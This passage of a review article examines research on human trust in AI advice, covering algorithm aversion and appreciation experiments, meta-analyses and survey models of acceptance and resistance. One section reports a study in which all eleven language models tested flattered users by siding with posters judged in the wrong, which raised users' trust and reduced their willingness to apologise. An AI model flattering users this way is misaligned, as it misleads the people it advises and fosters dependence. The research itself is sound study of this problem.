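Trust ratings did not differ between the two groups. They were higher for more reliable aids, averaging 3.1 out of 5 for an aid that was right 90% of the time and 2.3 for one that was right 65% of the time. In the mediator equations, the effect of the display on trust (a1) was close to zero, so the product a1·c2 was too. The improvement in reliance must therefore have come from something other than a change in trust.

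However, the participants rated their trust only once, at the end. If the details made them trust right recommendations more and wrong ones less, the two changes could have cancelled out in a general rating. An effect that seems not to involve trust might then be an improvement in what Lee and See call resolution. To find out, a study would need to collect trust ratings after each recommendation.

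Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its errors, possibly because they had too much to take in. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their display worked quickly because it used icons and graphs instead of text.

### Warmth and fluency

*How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a 2026 student thesis by Su, compared a supportive style of giving advice with a precise one. The 227 participants read about a woman who asks a chatbot how to protect her online account or whether to keep wearing a mask. The precise chatbot lists the steps to take. The supportive one first acknowledges her worries and asks about them, then gives much the same steps in gentler language.

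Su measured cognitive trust, which is confidence in the chatbot's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which is a sense that it cares. The supportive style raised affective trust by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Cognitive trust was 0.26 points lower with that style, though this difference could be due to chance.

Participants also rated how likely they would be to follow the advice in Anna's place. When Su considered both kinds of trust together, a one-point increase in cognitive trust went with a 0.63-point increase in this intention, and a one-point increase in affective trust went with a 0.08-point increase. Multiplying these figures by the supportive style's effects on each kind of trust gives a rough estimate of how the style would change intention, +0.03 points through affective trust and −0.16 through cognitive trust. A warmer assistant could therefore gain affective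 trust but slightly reduce people's intention to follow its advice.

The estimate depends on uncertain figures, and Su did not randomly vary trust, so people who already intended to follow the advice may have rated the chatbot as more competent to match that intention. The supportive replies were also longer and asked extra questions, so the two versions differed in more than tone. Affective trust predicted intentions when Anna faced little risk, but not when she faced more. If that result holds up, warmth matters most when a mistake would do little harm.

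Fluency is harder to separate from competence because a clear answer is partly what the user wanted. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* describes how coherent language and a confident tone can create an illusion of competence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites evidence that people rely more on a system that seems human. Length adds to the difficulty because longer answers leave more room for both good reasons and padding. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Su varied length separately.

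### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found it in all 11 models they tested. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

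Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. After eight rounds of conversation, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the critical version. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

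Agreement also raised trust in the model, although the researchers had decided its verdict before the conversation began. People rated the agreeable version 8% higher than the critical one on capability and reliability, and 9% higher on integrity. They were also more willing to use it again for similar questions. People called the two versions objective and fair about equally often.

This comparison may exaggerate the effect of flattery, because the other version was instructed to find fault. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people's dislike of unfair criticism. Comparing each version with a balanced model, or with no conversation, would have shown how much each one changed people's trust.

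In a second experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a real dispute from the Reddit forum and read one AI reply that agreed or disagreed with them, in either a machine-like or a friendly tone. With the machine-like tone, agreeing with the reader raised ratings of the AI's morality by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7. With the friendly tone, Cheng and colleagues' coefficients imply almost no increase, because the friendly tone raised ratings of the AI that disagreed. This suggests people can accept criticism from an assistant without thinking less of the assistant if the criticism is put kindly. Tone did not change how far people thought they were in the right.

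The switch rate cannot detect the harm in this case, because a flattering model rarely disagrees with the user. Someone who was already inclined not to apologise, and becomes certain after talking to the model, has not switched positions.

But people do not always choose the adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then consider eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. For someone who put family first, one adviser recommended keeping the time because children need their parents. The second also recommended keeping the time, but because it would leave the person free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would support the family.

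When people chose which adviser they would want to ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. The adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons got 31%, and the one that matched only their decision got 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they care about.

People may simply have chosen the adviser that recommended the decision they preferred, regardless of its reasons. Two advisers recommended the option that fitted the person's values, and only the third recommended the other option. If people chose purely by the decision and preferred the other option in 40% of cases, the third adviser would be chosen 40% of the time and the first two 30% each, which is almost exactly what happened. The first two advisers differed only in their reasons and did about equally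 well, so there is little sign that shared reasons mattered. A fourth adviser, recommending the other option for reasons the person did not share, would have separated the two explanations. People also may not have favoured the decision that the researchers inferred from their values.

People no longer preferred the third adviser when they considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job applicants. They also became more reluctant to use any of them as the AI's role grew. They declined all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting a message and 38% of choices about letting an adviser act for them. Park and colleagues did not measure trust or the quality of people's decisions, so this shows only that liking an adviser's answers is not enough to make people hand over a task.

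### Whether laboratory users care enough

Participants in these experiments had little to lose by accepting a wrong answer. Bo and colleagues offered a bonus of up to 26 cents for right answers, and people earned seven cents on average. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same. Lee and See define trust as requiring vulnerability, and these participants were hardly vulnerable. They may also have seen no point in opening a link, so the experiments could overstate over-reliance and understate the value of sources.

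The bias could also go the other way. Bo and colleagues note that participants may guess that the study is about reliance and become more careful than usual. Villavicencio and colleagues put links and a search panel next to each question, which may have encouraged people to check, while a user in a hurry at home may never think of checking.

Studies with experts partly answer the objection, because professionals know the subject and have habits formed in work with real consequences. Such studies are rare. In Wischnewski and colleagues' review of 96 papers on calibrating trust, 29 laboratory studies recruited students and eight recruited experts, and none of the studies took place in the field. But the clinicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues and the very experienced radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues also often followed wrong advice. Over-reliance in the laboratory therefore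 doesn't happen only because participants know too little or are paid too little to care.

Still, those clinicians and radiologists were judging test cases, so their mistakes could not harm a patient. The studies also measured how often experts follow bad advice, not whether a confidence score, a link or a reminder would help them. An expert may see at a glance that a source does not support the answer, or may be so sure of the answer that they never open the source.

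## Experiments on resistance: when people prefer a human to a machine

Researchers can measure resistance directly by giving everyone the same advice but telling some people it came from a person and others it came from a machine. Any difference in how the two groups respond must then come from the label. People show algorithm aversion if they give the advice less weight when told it came from a machine, and algorithm appreciation if they give it more.

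To compare results across experiments, researchers usually convert them to Cohen's d:

d = (average response to the AI − average response to the human) / standard deviation

A negative d means that people responded better to the human. If people rate a human surgeon 4.5 and an automated one 4.2 on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, d is −0.2.

The label "a doctor" implies years of training and a licence, while "an algorithm" could mean almost anything. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, object that some experiments gave people less information about the algorithm than about the human. Participants in such experiments may prefer the doctor because they know more about the doctor, not because they dislike machines.

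### The founding experiments

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people used the applications of real business school students to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, each participant saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, 15 of their own, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

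People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it predicted much better than they did. Its predictions correlated with the students' actual results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for people's predictions. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model and the human perform saw the model do better. The aversion also appeared when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so people's pride in their own predictions does not fully explain it.

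Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are averse to algorithms they have seen make mistakes. Many later writers cite this work as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants in the same work who had not seen the model's results chose it more often than the human.

In Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants made an estimate, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. The advice was always an average of other people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to those people or to an algorithm. The table shows the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

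| Task | From "an algorithm" | From other people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting the chart positions of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how much someone would like a potential date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Specialists had not expected this result. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, the researchers expected, on average, that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight.

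These participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and the human advisers had no special expertise. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

In medicine, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) reported that people were less likely to use a health service from an AI than a comparable one from a human, and would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way round. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the studies, in which people compared two providers on a seven-point scale with 4 as the point of indifference. People preferred the AI when it was more accurate than the human, with average ratings from 4.64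 to 5.97.

In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They had found that people's preference for a superior AI was weaker than their preference for an equally superior human. Both sides are right about the data, since people gave up some accuracy to have a human provider, but not an unlimited amount.

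In another of the 2019 studies, people chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Automation counted against a provider by an average of 29.8 points, while the scores for accuracy and price were 26.5 and −2.2. Longoni and colleagues conclude that provider type mattered most, closely followed by accuracy. However, accuracy varied only between 81% and 87%, and a different range could have changed this ranking. Scores for automation also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 52 points. If these scores followed a bell curve, about 28% of people would have preferred the automated provider at equal accuracy and price.

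### What the pooled results say

In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans over AI (d = −0.21). If we picked at random one person who had judged the human and one who had judged the AI, the first would have responded more favourably about 56% of the time.

The 95% confidence interval for this average runs from −0.29 to −0.14. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in another comparison of the same general kind would fall, is far wider, from about −1.20 to 0.78. The person judging the human would respond more favourably about 80% of the time at the lower end, and the person judging the AI would do so about 71% of the time at the upper end. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people would favour the AI in about a third of comparisons.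 More participants would not narrow the prediction interval much, because about 96% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. A hospital or a bank can therefore learn very little from the average about how people will respond to its own system.

Some of the variation comes from whether the human is an expert. The average was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not, which helps explain why Logg and colleagues found appreciation. The average was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. It also moved closer to zero over time, from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards. The newest of these studies date from 2023, so most participants had little or no experience with conversational assistants.

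To explain the conflicting results, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI aversion or appreciation?* that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the task does not require personal treatment. For example, someone might prefer a machine for forecasting airline traffic but a person for planning their cancer treatment, even if they thought the machine was equally good at both tasks. Across 442 effects from 163 studies, people preferred the AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and the human when at least one failed (d = −0.50).

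The first condition is close to what Lee and See call trust based on performance. But the groups of studies being compared differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that raising people's opinion of an AI's capability would turn aversion into appreciation.

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) estimated the effects of several features together, using 287 effect sizes from 136 studies. The average effect size (d) was −0.15. The table shows how much each feature raised or lowered d when the others stayed the same.

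| Feature | Change in d |
|---|---|
| People think the AI is more capable than humans | +0.48 |
| Participants earn more for good performance | +0.36 |
| The AI carries out the decision instead of advising | −0.34 |
| The task involves sensitive personal data | −0.23 |
| The task involves moral judgement | −0.20 |

The estimate for capability agrees with Qin and colleagues, but only 21 of the 287 effects came from experiments in which the AI seemed more capable. The third row suggests that people also care who makes the decision. That could be because they want control for its own sake or want to catch the machine's mistakes.

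The meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots, whereas Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. They included different studies and grouped them differently, so someone designing a robot can't safely rely on either result.

### Judging advice and having to act on it

Another meta-analysis, summarised by the American Marketing Association in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, compared people who must decide whether to follow advice with bystanders who only evaluate it. The decision-makers generally preferred human advice, but the bystanders showed no significant preference. The decision-makers' preference was weaker when the matter felt distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

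This fits Lee and See's definition of trust, which requires vulnerability. A bystander who rates a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a doctor is judging the plan's quality. She needs to trust the AI only when her own health depends on the plan. Fewer people may therefore follow the advice than bystanders' ratings suggest.

The evidence on whether behaviour shows more resistance than attitudes is mixed. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance in behaviour than in attitudes once they accounted for other features, but no significant difference in the simple averages. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, studies of behaviour showed slightly less aversion than the rest, though this could be due to chance. Only 15% of their effects came from measures of behaviour and 5% from field settings, so most of this literature is about what people say they would do.

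People who read political messages mostly judge them for themselves. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The increase was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not significant (the confidence interval ran from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger). Labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

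Readers could follow the argument for themselves, so they had less need to trust its author. Medical advice is harder for lay people to check. *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice* (MDLinx, 2024) reports a 2024 experiment by psychologists at the University of Würzburg. People rated advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, if they believed an AI was involved. This held even when they could assume that a doctor had given the advice with an AI's help. A doctor's involvement therefore does not always reassure people, although Longoni and colleagues had found no reluctance when a human oversaw the AI's decisions.

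Labels can also change real behaviour. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a field experiment by Xu and others on a truck-sharing platform. When a voice chatbot said at the start of a call that it was an AI, drivers' response rate fell by 11%. A driver might hang up because he doesn't trust the chatbot to understand him, but he might also do so because hanging up on a machine feels less rude, which has nothing to do with its competence.

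### How much of the preference is distrust?

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether confidence explained their participants' choices. Participants rated their confidence in the model's predictions and in the human's from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much seeing the model's results affected the decision to choose the model through each rating (the product a1·c2 in the mediator equations). The first column below shows a1, the change in average confidence in the model. The other columns give 95% confidence intervals for the effect through each rating.

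| Study | Change in confidence in the model | Effect through confidence in the model | Effect through confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model or self | −0.55 | −0.165 to −0.070 | −0.029 to 0.013 |
| Airline passengers, model or self | −0.17 | −0.071 to −0.004 | −0.073 to 0.004 |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | −0.33 | −0.112 to −0.060 | −0.033 to 0.027 |
| Students, model or another person | −0.43 | −0.174 to −0.068 | −0.043 to 0.026 |

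In all four studies, the effect through confidence in the model is clearly below zero, and the effect through confidence in the human is not. We would expect this if people rejected the model because they had lost trust in it. But participants rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have reported low confidence in the model to justify their choice.

Even if the ratings are accurate, lost confidence does not fully explain the preference for the human. After seeing the model's results, people were on average about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most chose the human. So did most of those who rated the two equally, although the formula that subtracts self-confidence from trust predicts that they would have no preference. Most people seem to have needed more confidence in the model than in the human before they would choose it.

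Resistance can also grow when trust in the machine stays the same. In another study, Dietvorst and colleagues made the bonus easier to earn for some participants by paying for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the right answer. These people chose the model less often than the other participants did. They were about as confident in the model as the others (2.84 against 2.73) but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67), and their self-confidence accounted for the effect on their choices. Telling them more about the model's merits would not have addressed the reason for their resistance.

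Longoni and colleagues found a more specific worry, which they call uniqueness neglect, that a machine will overlook what is unusual about one's own case. This worry mediated resistance to medical AI, and the resistance disappeared when the AI tailored its care to the individual. A patient may accept that the AI is right about 90% of patients and still expect it to be wrong about her, so evidence about patients like her might reassure her where a published accuracy rate would not.

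Researchers often cannot tell from choices alone whether a person doubts the machine or objects to it for another reason. Imagine two patients who both choose a human doctor unless an AI is at least five percentage points more accurate. The first thinks the AI will do five points worse on her unusual condition than its average suggests. The second believes the stated figures but wants a person to answer for the decision. If a trial then shows that the AI does as well on the first patient's condition as it does on average, she no longer has a reason to prefer the doctor at equal accuracy. The second patient already believed the figures, so the trial would not change her mind, and she would still require the five-point advantage.

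Zehnle and colleagues' results over time suggest that doubts about competence may no longer be the main reason people resist AI. In studies from 2020 onwards, people judged the performance and competence of AI about as favourably as those of humans (d = 0.02), but their feelings and behaviour were still less favourable towards AI (d = −0.17 and −0.19). If resistance came only from doubts about competence, it should have faded along with them. The three figures come from partly different experiments, though, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the tasks.

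### Giving up control for a better result

Schaap and colleagues tested how people weigh control against results. Each participant compared an algorithm with a human expert and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The researchers told participants what result to expect from each, and whether it would only advise them or decide for them. In the first experiment, 211 people imagined investing part of their income, with an expected profit of either 3% or 21%. In the second, 210 people received £1 to invest, supposedly for real, with the same expected profits. In the third, 210 people imagined a dating service that was either 75% or 95% accurate in matching them with a partner.

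| | Imagined investment | Paid investment | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average preference | 3.75 | 4.09 | 3.50 |
| Gain for the algorithm from offering better results | 2.40 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Gain for the algorithm from leaving the user in control | 0.50 | No clear effect | 1.70 |

The average did not differ significantly from 4, the point of no preference, in either investment experiment. People significantly preferred the human only in the dating experiment, and that preference was small (d = −0.23).

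The control options were the same throughout, but they mattered more than three times as much for dating as for imagined investments. We can roughly estimate from the published averages which people would prefer if the algorithm offered better results but made the decision, while the human offered worse results but let them decide. The preference would be about 5.6 for the imagined investment, clearly favoring the algorithm, and about 3.5 for dating, slightly favoring the human. People would therefore let an algorithm make an investment decision for a higher profit, but would not readily let one choose their date for a 20-point gain in accuracy.

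The dating experiment also suggests that people can resist losing control to a human as well as to a machine. Preferences moved towards the human by 1.70 points when the algorithm took the decision away, and towards the algorithm by 1.69 when the human matchmaker did. Irlenbusch describes a similar finding by Ivanova-Stenzel, whose participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than the participants. In such cases, a study that only compared people's own decisions with a machine's could misread a general wish for control as algorithm aversion.

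Schaap and colleagues did not measure trust. Some participants may have doubted the stated results and wanted control to protect themselves from a bad decision. The investment stakes were tiny, and the dating choices were imaginary. Someone investing their pension might care much more about keeping the final say.

The wish for control suggests that letting people adjust an algorithm could reduce their resistance, even if they do not trust its accuracy more. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. But the algorithm may lose some of its advantage if their changes make its answers worse. Irlenbusch cites a study by Kim and others in which managers overrode an algorithm's recommendations to pursue other aims, which reduced its predictive gains.

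### Dignity, fairness and responsibility

A person can also believe that an AI would decide well and still object to letting it decide. Irlenbusch draws on work by Hannon, Ciriello and Gal to argue that resistance may be principled, based on agency, dignity or moral duty, and that researchers should not always treat it as irrational. A defendant might accept that a program predicts reoffending better than a judge does, but insist that only another person has the right to send him to prison. His trust in the program's accuracy could be perfectly calibrated, and proof that the program was even more accurate would not address his objection.

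In some experiments, doubts about AI's competence probably don't explain why people prefer human work. In an experiment by Friedrichsen and others, described by Irlenbusch, listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human music when they did not know its origin, but would pay much less once they learned that an AI had made it. They had heard the music, so they could judge its quality without trusting the AI. They may have wanted to support a musician, or cared whether a person had meant something by the song. When Lane and others auctioned art, buyers on average offered nearly the same for human and AI work, but people who liked technology paid more for the AI's work and people hostile to AI strongly preferred the human's.

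A human decision can also show kindness in a way that a score cannot. Bauer and Gill found that when a decision-maker overrode an algorithm's score in someone's favour, that person took it as a real act of kindness. People would not necessarily see the same decision from an AI this way.

Moral objections can rest partly on beliefs that evidence could change. Li and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and Bartels in which people objected to AI making moral trade-offs because they believed it would consider only consequences. Showing that a system also respects people's rights might answer that objection. Similarly, someone who refuses to give a system her medical records may doubt that its operator will handle them properly, and a good record of handling data could lead her to trust it. In Lee and See's terms, these doubts concern process and purpose, so showing that the system performs well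 would not be enough to remove them.

Whether people resist a machine also depends on how much they trust the human alternative. In a recruitment experiment by Avery and others, telling applicants that an AI would assess them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. Pethig and Kroenung found that women were more likely to choose an algorithmic assessment when the alternative was a man, partly because they thought the algorithm was more objective. These women may not have trusted the algorithm much, since they only had to trust it more than the person who would otherwise have judged them.

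Feeling responsible for a decision can make people more or less willing to rely on an algorithm. Allen and Choudhury found that experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting inaccurate advice. A doctor may have reason to reject an AI's suggestion because she will have to explain a wrong diagnosis to the patient's family, and a questionnaire about the AI's reliability may not detect that reason. Giving such workers more say over the system, or less of the blame for its errors, might reduce their resistance more than raising their trust would.

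In moral decisions, though, people may choose an AI to avoid responsibility. Hüholt and Szech gave participants choices that affected real charitable donations, and found that they delegated these choices to an AI more often than to another person. Feier and others found that people who delegated a task to a machine were punished less harshly when it failed, but that people who delegated to another person received no similar leniency.

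## Surveys of trust, distrust and the intention to use or refuse AI

Experiments on resistance show which adviser people choose, but researchers often have to infer why. In surveys, they ask about the reasons directly. Typically, several hundred people rate statements about how useful an AI tool is, how far they trust it and whether they intend to use it. The researchers then fit a structural equation model, which is a set of regression equations estimated together. One part of the model combines the answers to related statements into a score for each attitude. The other part estimates how the scores are related, based on assumptions the researchers made beforehand about which attitudes influence which others.

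In *What Needs Attention?* (2025), a survey of software developers, the path coefficient from trust in generative AI to the intention to use it was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.58). If two developers are alike on the other traits in the equation, such as tolerance for risk and confidence with computers, but differ by one standard deviation in trust, the one with more trust should score 0.49 standard deviations higher on intention, on average. The coefficient for risk tolerance was smaller, at 0.20.

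The number on an arrow describes how the scores go together, but the arrow's direction is an assumption. Suppose usefulness correlates with trust at 0.6, trust with intention at 0.5, and usefulness with intention at 0.3. A model in which usefulness leads to trust and trust leads to intention fits perfectly, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The reverse order, in which people who have decided to use a tool come to trust it and then call it useful, fits just as well. So does a model in which trust affects both usefulness and intention. Measures of fit can't distinguish between these models, because all three imply the same correlations.

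Researchers place trust at different points in the causal chain that leads to AI use. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, cites a survey by Choung and others in which trust in voice assistants affected the intention to use them partly by making them seem more useful. Most acceptance models put usefulness first. Ramli, Hashim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust In Students’ Voluntary Use of ChatGPT and Generative Ai*, reviewed studies of students that variously treated trust as a cause, a mediator, a moderator or an outcome.

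### Does usefulness work through trust?

Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies with 36,403 participants into a single model in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes in the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*. The path from perceived usefulness to trust was 0.75 and the path from trust to intention to use AI was 0.43, which multiply to an indirect effect of 0.32. A second route ran from performance expectancy through attitudes towards AI to intention, with paths of 0.75 and 0.40 and an indirect effect of 0.30. Samaniego Cho and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about what AI can do for them influence their intention to use it in large part through trust and attitudes.

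The two routes may be less distinct than they look. Perceived usefulness and performance expectancy are terms from two theories of technology acceptance for roughly the same belief, that a tool will help one do things better. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026), another meta-analysis, treats them as one variable. If researchers who follow one theory tend to ask about trust and those who follow the other tend to ask about attitudes, two routes could appear even though there is only one process.

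The combined model also rests on incomplete data. Five variables have ten correlations between them, so 43 complete data sets would provide 430 correlations, but the model uses only 110. Each of the ten correlations therefore comes from about 11 data sets on average, and the correlation between usefulness and trust may come from different people than the correlation between trust and intention.

A path of 0.75 also suggests that usefulness and trust may not be fully separate attitudes. By Lee and See's definition, trusting a system is close to finding it useful. If the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing, trust will appear to mediate the effect of usefulness whether or not it does.

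Averages like these are also a poor guide to any particular group. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* pools results published in 2026, with 11 to 20 studies for each path. Usefulness predicted intention at 0.33 on average, but at 0.27 in Chinese samples and 0.37 elsewhere. For four of the six paths, the prediction interval included zero, so a new survey could easily find no relationship.

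### Distrust and resistance

Most of these models are meant to explain acceptance, but *Dark Side of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Consumer Behaviour*, examines refusal. It combines 302 effects from 30 studies of AI in consumer services and compares five kinds of perceived risk: performance, social, emotional, privacy and security, and ethical. Privacy and ethical risks were the strongest predictors of distrust, and distrust predicted resistance.

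If that ranking reflects causes, making a chatbot more accurate would not address the main sources of distrust. Some of that distrust may be deserved. For example, a customer may be right to suspect that the company will sell her conversations. Surveys record such suspicions without testing whether they are correct, so "distrust" in this literature does not mean what it means in Lee and See's diagram.

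Social and emotional risks were a bigger source of distrust in developing economies and collectivist cultures, and ethical concerns were a bigger source in countries where people were more used to digital technology. The samples differed in many other ways, so these comparisons do not show that culture or digital experience caused the difference.

The meta-analysis reports a total of 109,758 participants, which would be about 3,700 per study, a very large number for surveys of this type. Dividing the total by the 302 effects gives 363, an ordinary sample size, so the total may count the same people several times. If so, there is considerably less evidence than the total suggests, though still a substantial amount.

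An earlier meta-analysis had a similar result for privacy. *The Dark side of Artificial intelligence in Marketing*, by Barari, Ferm and colleagues, combined 45 studies with 19,503 participants. It found that privacy concern, perceived risk and the worry about being treated as an average case, which Longoni and colleagues had identified in medicine, were associated with lower trust and less favourable customer responses. But the paper's "behavioural responses" are purchase intention, loyalty and well-being, so "behaviour" in this literature may not refer to observed actions.

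Resistance may also be more than a lack of acceptance. *Understanding acceptance and resistance toward generative AI technologies*, a survey of students, measured resistance and acceptance separately. Its "functional factors" are how useful, easy to use and reliable students found the tools, and its "risk factors" are their worries about privacy, security and ethics.

| | Path to acceptance | Path to resistance |
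|---|---|---|
| Functional factors | 0.65 | −0.32 |
| Risk factors | −0.22 | 0.49 |

Usefulness seems to matter more for accepting the tools, and risk more for resisting them. The two columns don't have the same numbers with opposite signs, as they would if resistance were simply the opposite of acceptance. On this reading, a university that advertised the benefits of a tool would win over some students but do much less to address other students' objections.

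The pattern may instead come from people who agree with almost any statement, as with Jian's trust questionnaire, because they make every relationship in the table more positive. Subtracting 0.15 from all four numbers gives 0.50 and −0.47 in the first row and −0.37 and 0.34 in the second, so the two numbers in each row become nearly equal in size, with opposite signs. Path coefficients do not add up this simply, but a modest tendency to agree could account for most of the original difference in size.

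### Students who rely on AI and resist it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In GenAI we trust*, surveyed 682 university students who used generative AI to learn languages, then interviewed 40 students to confirm and refine their model of how trust affects the intention to use AI. They found that trust affected intention through both reliance and resistance.

An invented example shows how two such routes combine. If the path from trust to reliance is 0.5 and the path from reliance to intention is 0.4, the route through reliance contributes their product, 0.20. If trust also reduces resistance and resistance reduces intention, each with a path of −0.3, the route through resistance adds 0.09. A teacher could then strengthen students' intention to use the tool either by encouraging them to rely on it or by addressing their objections to it.

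Placing reliance before intention is unusual, because in Lee and See's account intention comes first. The order makes sense for people who already use a tool, since someone who has relied on a chatbot all term will probably plan to keep using it. But "intention" here is then closer to a decision to continue than a decision to start.

Wang and colleagues also found that perceived risk affected how trust was related to reliance and resistance, and that students' ability to direct their own learning affected whether they acted on their intentions. The second finding implies that the same intention leads to different amounts of use in different students, which matters for anyone who treats intention as a stand-in for use.

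Everyone in the survey had used generative AI for languages. This excluded students who had never tried it because they distrusted it, who are the clearest cases of resistance. Many student surveys have this gap, which probably makes them more useful for explaining why users hesitate than why non-users refuse.

### Trust as a moderator

A few surveys test whether trust changes the effects of other variables. In *Psychological drivers and barriers affecting students' sustained usage intention of AIGC tools*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 528 Chinese students about generative AI. They tested four interaction terms, each the product of trust and another variable. The coefficients were 0.078 for searching for information, 0.080 for learning needs, 0.066 for perceived risk and 0.067 for perceived cost. Adding each coefficient to that variable's main path coefficient gives the variable's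 approximate effect on the intention to keep using AI when trust is one standard deviation above average, and subtracting it gives the effect when trust is one standard deviation below.

| Effect on intention of | Low trust | Average trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Learning needs | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Perceived risk | −0.25 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
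| Perceived cost | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.04 |

If these differences are taken at face value, perceived risk matters about twice as much among students with little trust as among those with a lot.

The statistical support is weak, though. The four p-values lie between 0.026 and 0.043, and none is below the 0.0125 threshold that the usual correction for four tests requires. The confidence interval for cost includes zero. The coefficient on the product of trust and learning needs was 0.189 among undergraduates but −0.042 among postgraduates, so the overall coefficient of 0.080 is not a good estimate for either group.

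It is also unclear what the trust score measures. Its four items cover whether the tool gives accurate information, supports the student's learning needs, protects personal data and is worth the cost. These are favourable versions of the same factors whose effects trust is supposed to change. The published reliability implies that answers to the four items correlated at about 0.75 on average, even though the items cover quite different things. Yet students with higher trust scores, which include confidence in data protection, were no less worried about the tool's risks. The correlation between trust and perceived risk was 0.08, when one would expect it to be clearly negative.

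Another survey seems to contradict the result for risk. *Preservice mathematics teachers AI adoption intentions* found that higher perceived risk weakened the relationship between trust and intention among trainee mathematics teachers. Huang and colleagues report that trust softens the effect of risk, which implies that trust matters more to people who see more risk. The two studies treat different variables as the moderator, but the equation contains the same product of trust and risk whichever one is called the moderator. That product must therefore have had opposite signs in the two studies.

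Both results are plausible. Trust should matter little when nothing is at stake, and it may also matter little when the danger seems too great for any ordinary level of trust to overcome. A study that covers low and moderate risk could then find that trust matters more as risk rises, while a study that covers high risk could find the opposite. The interactions are so small that chance is just as good an explanation.

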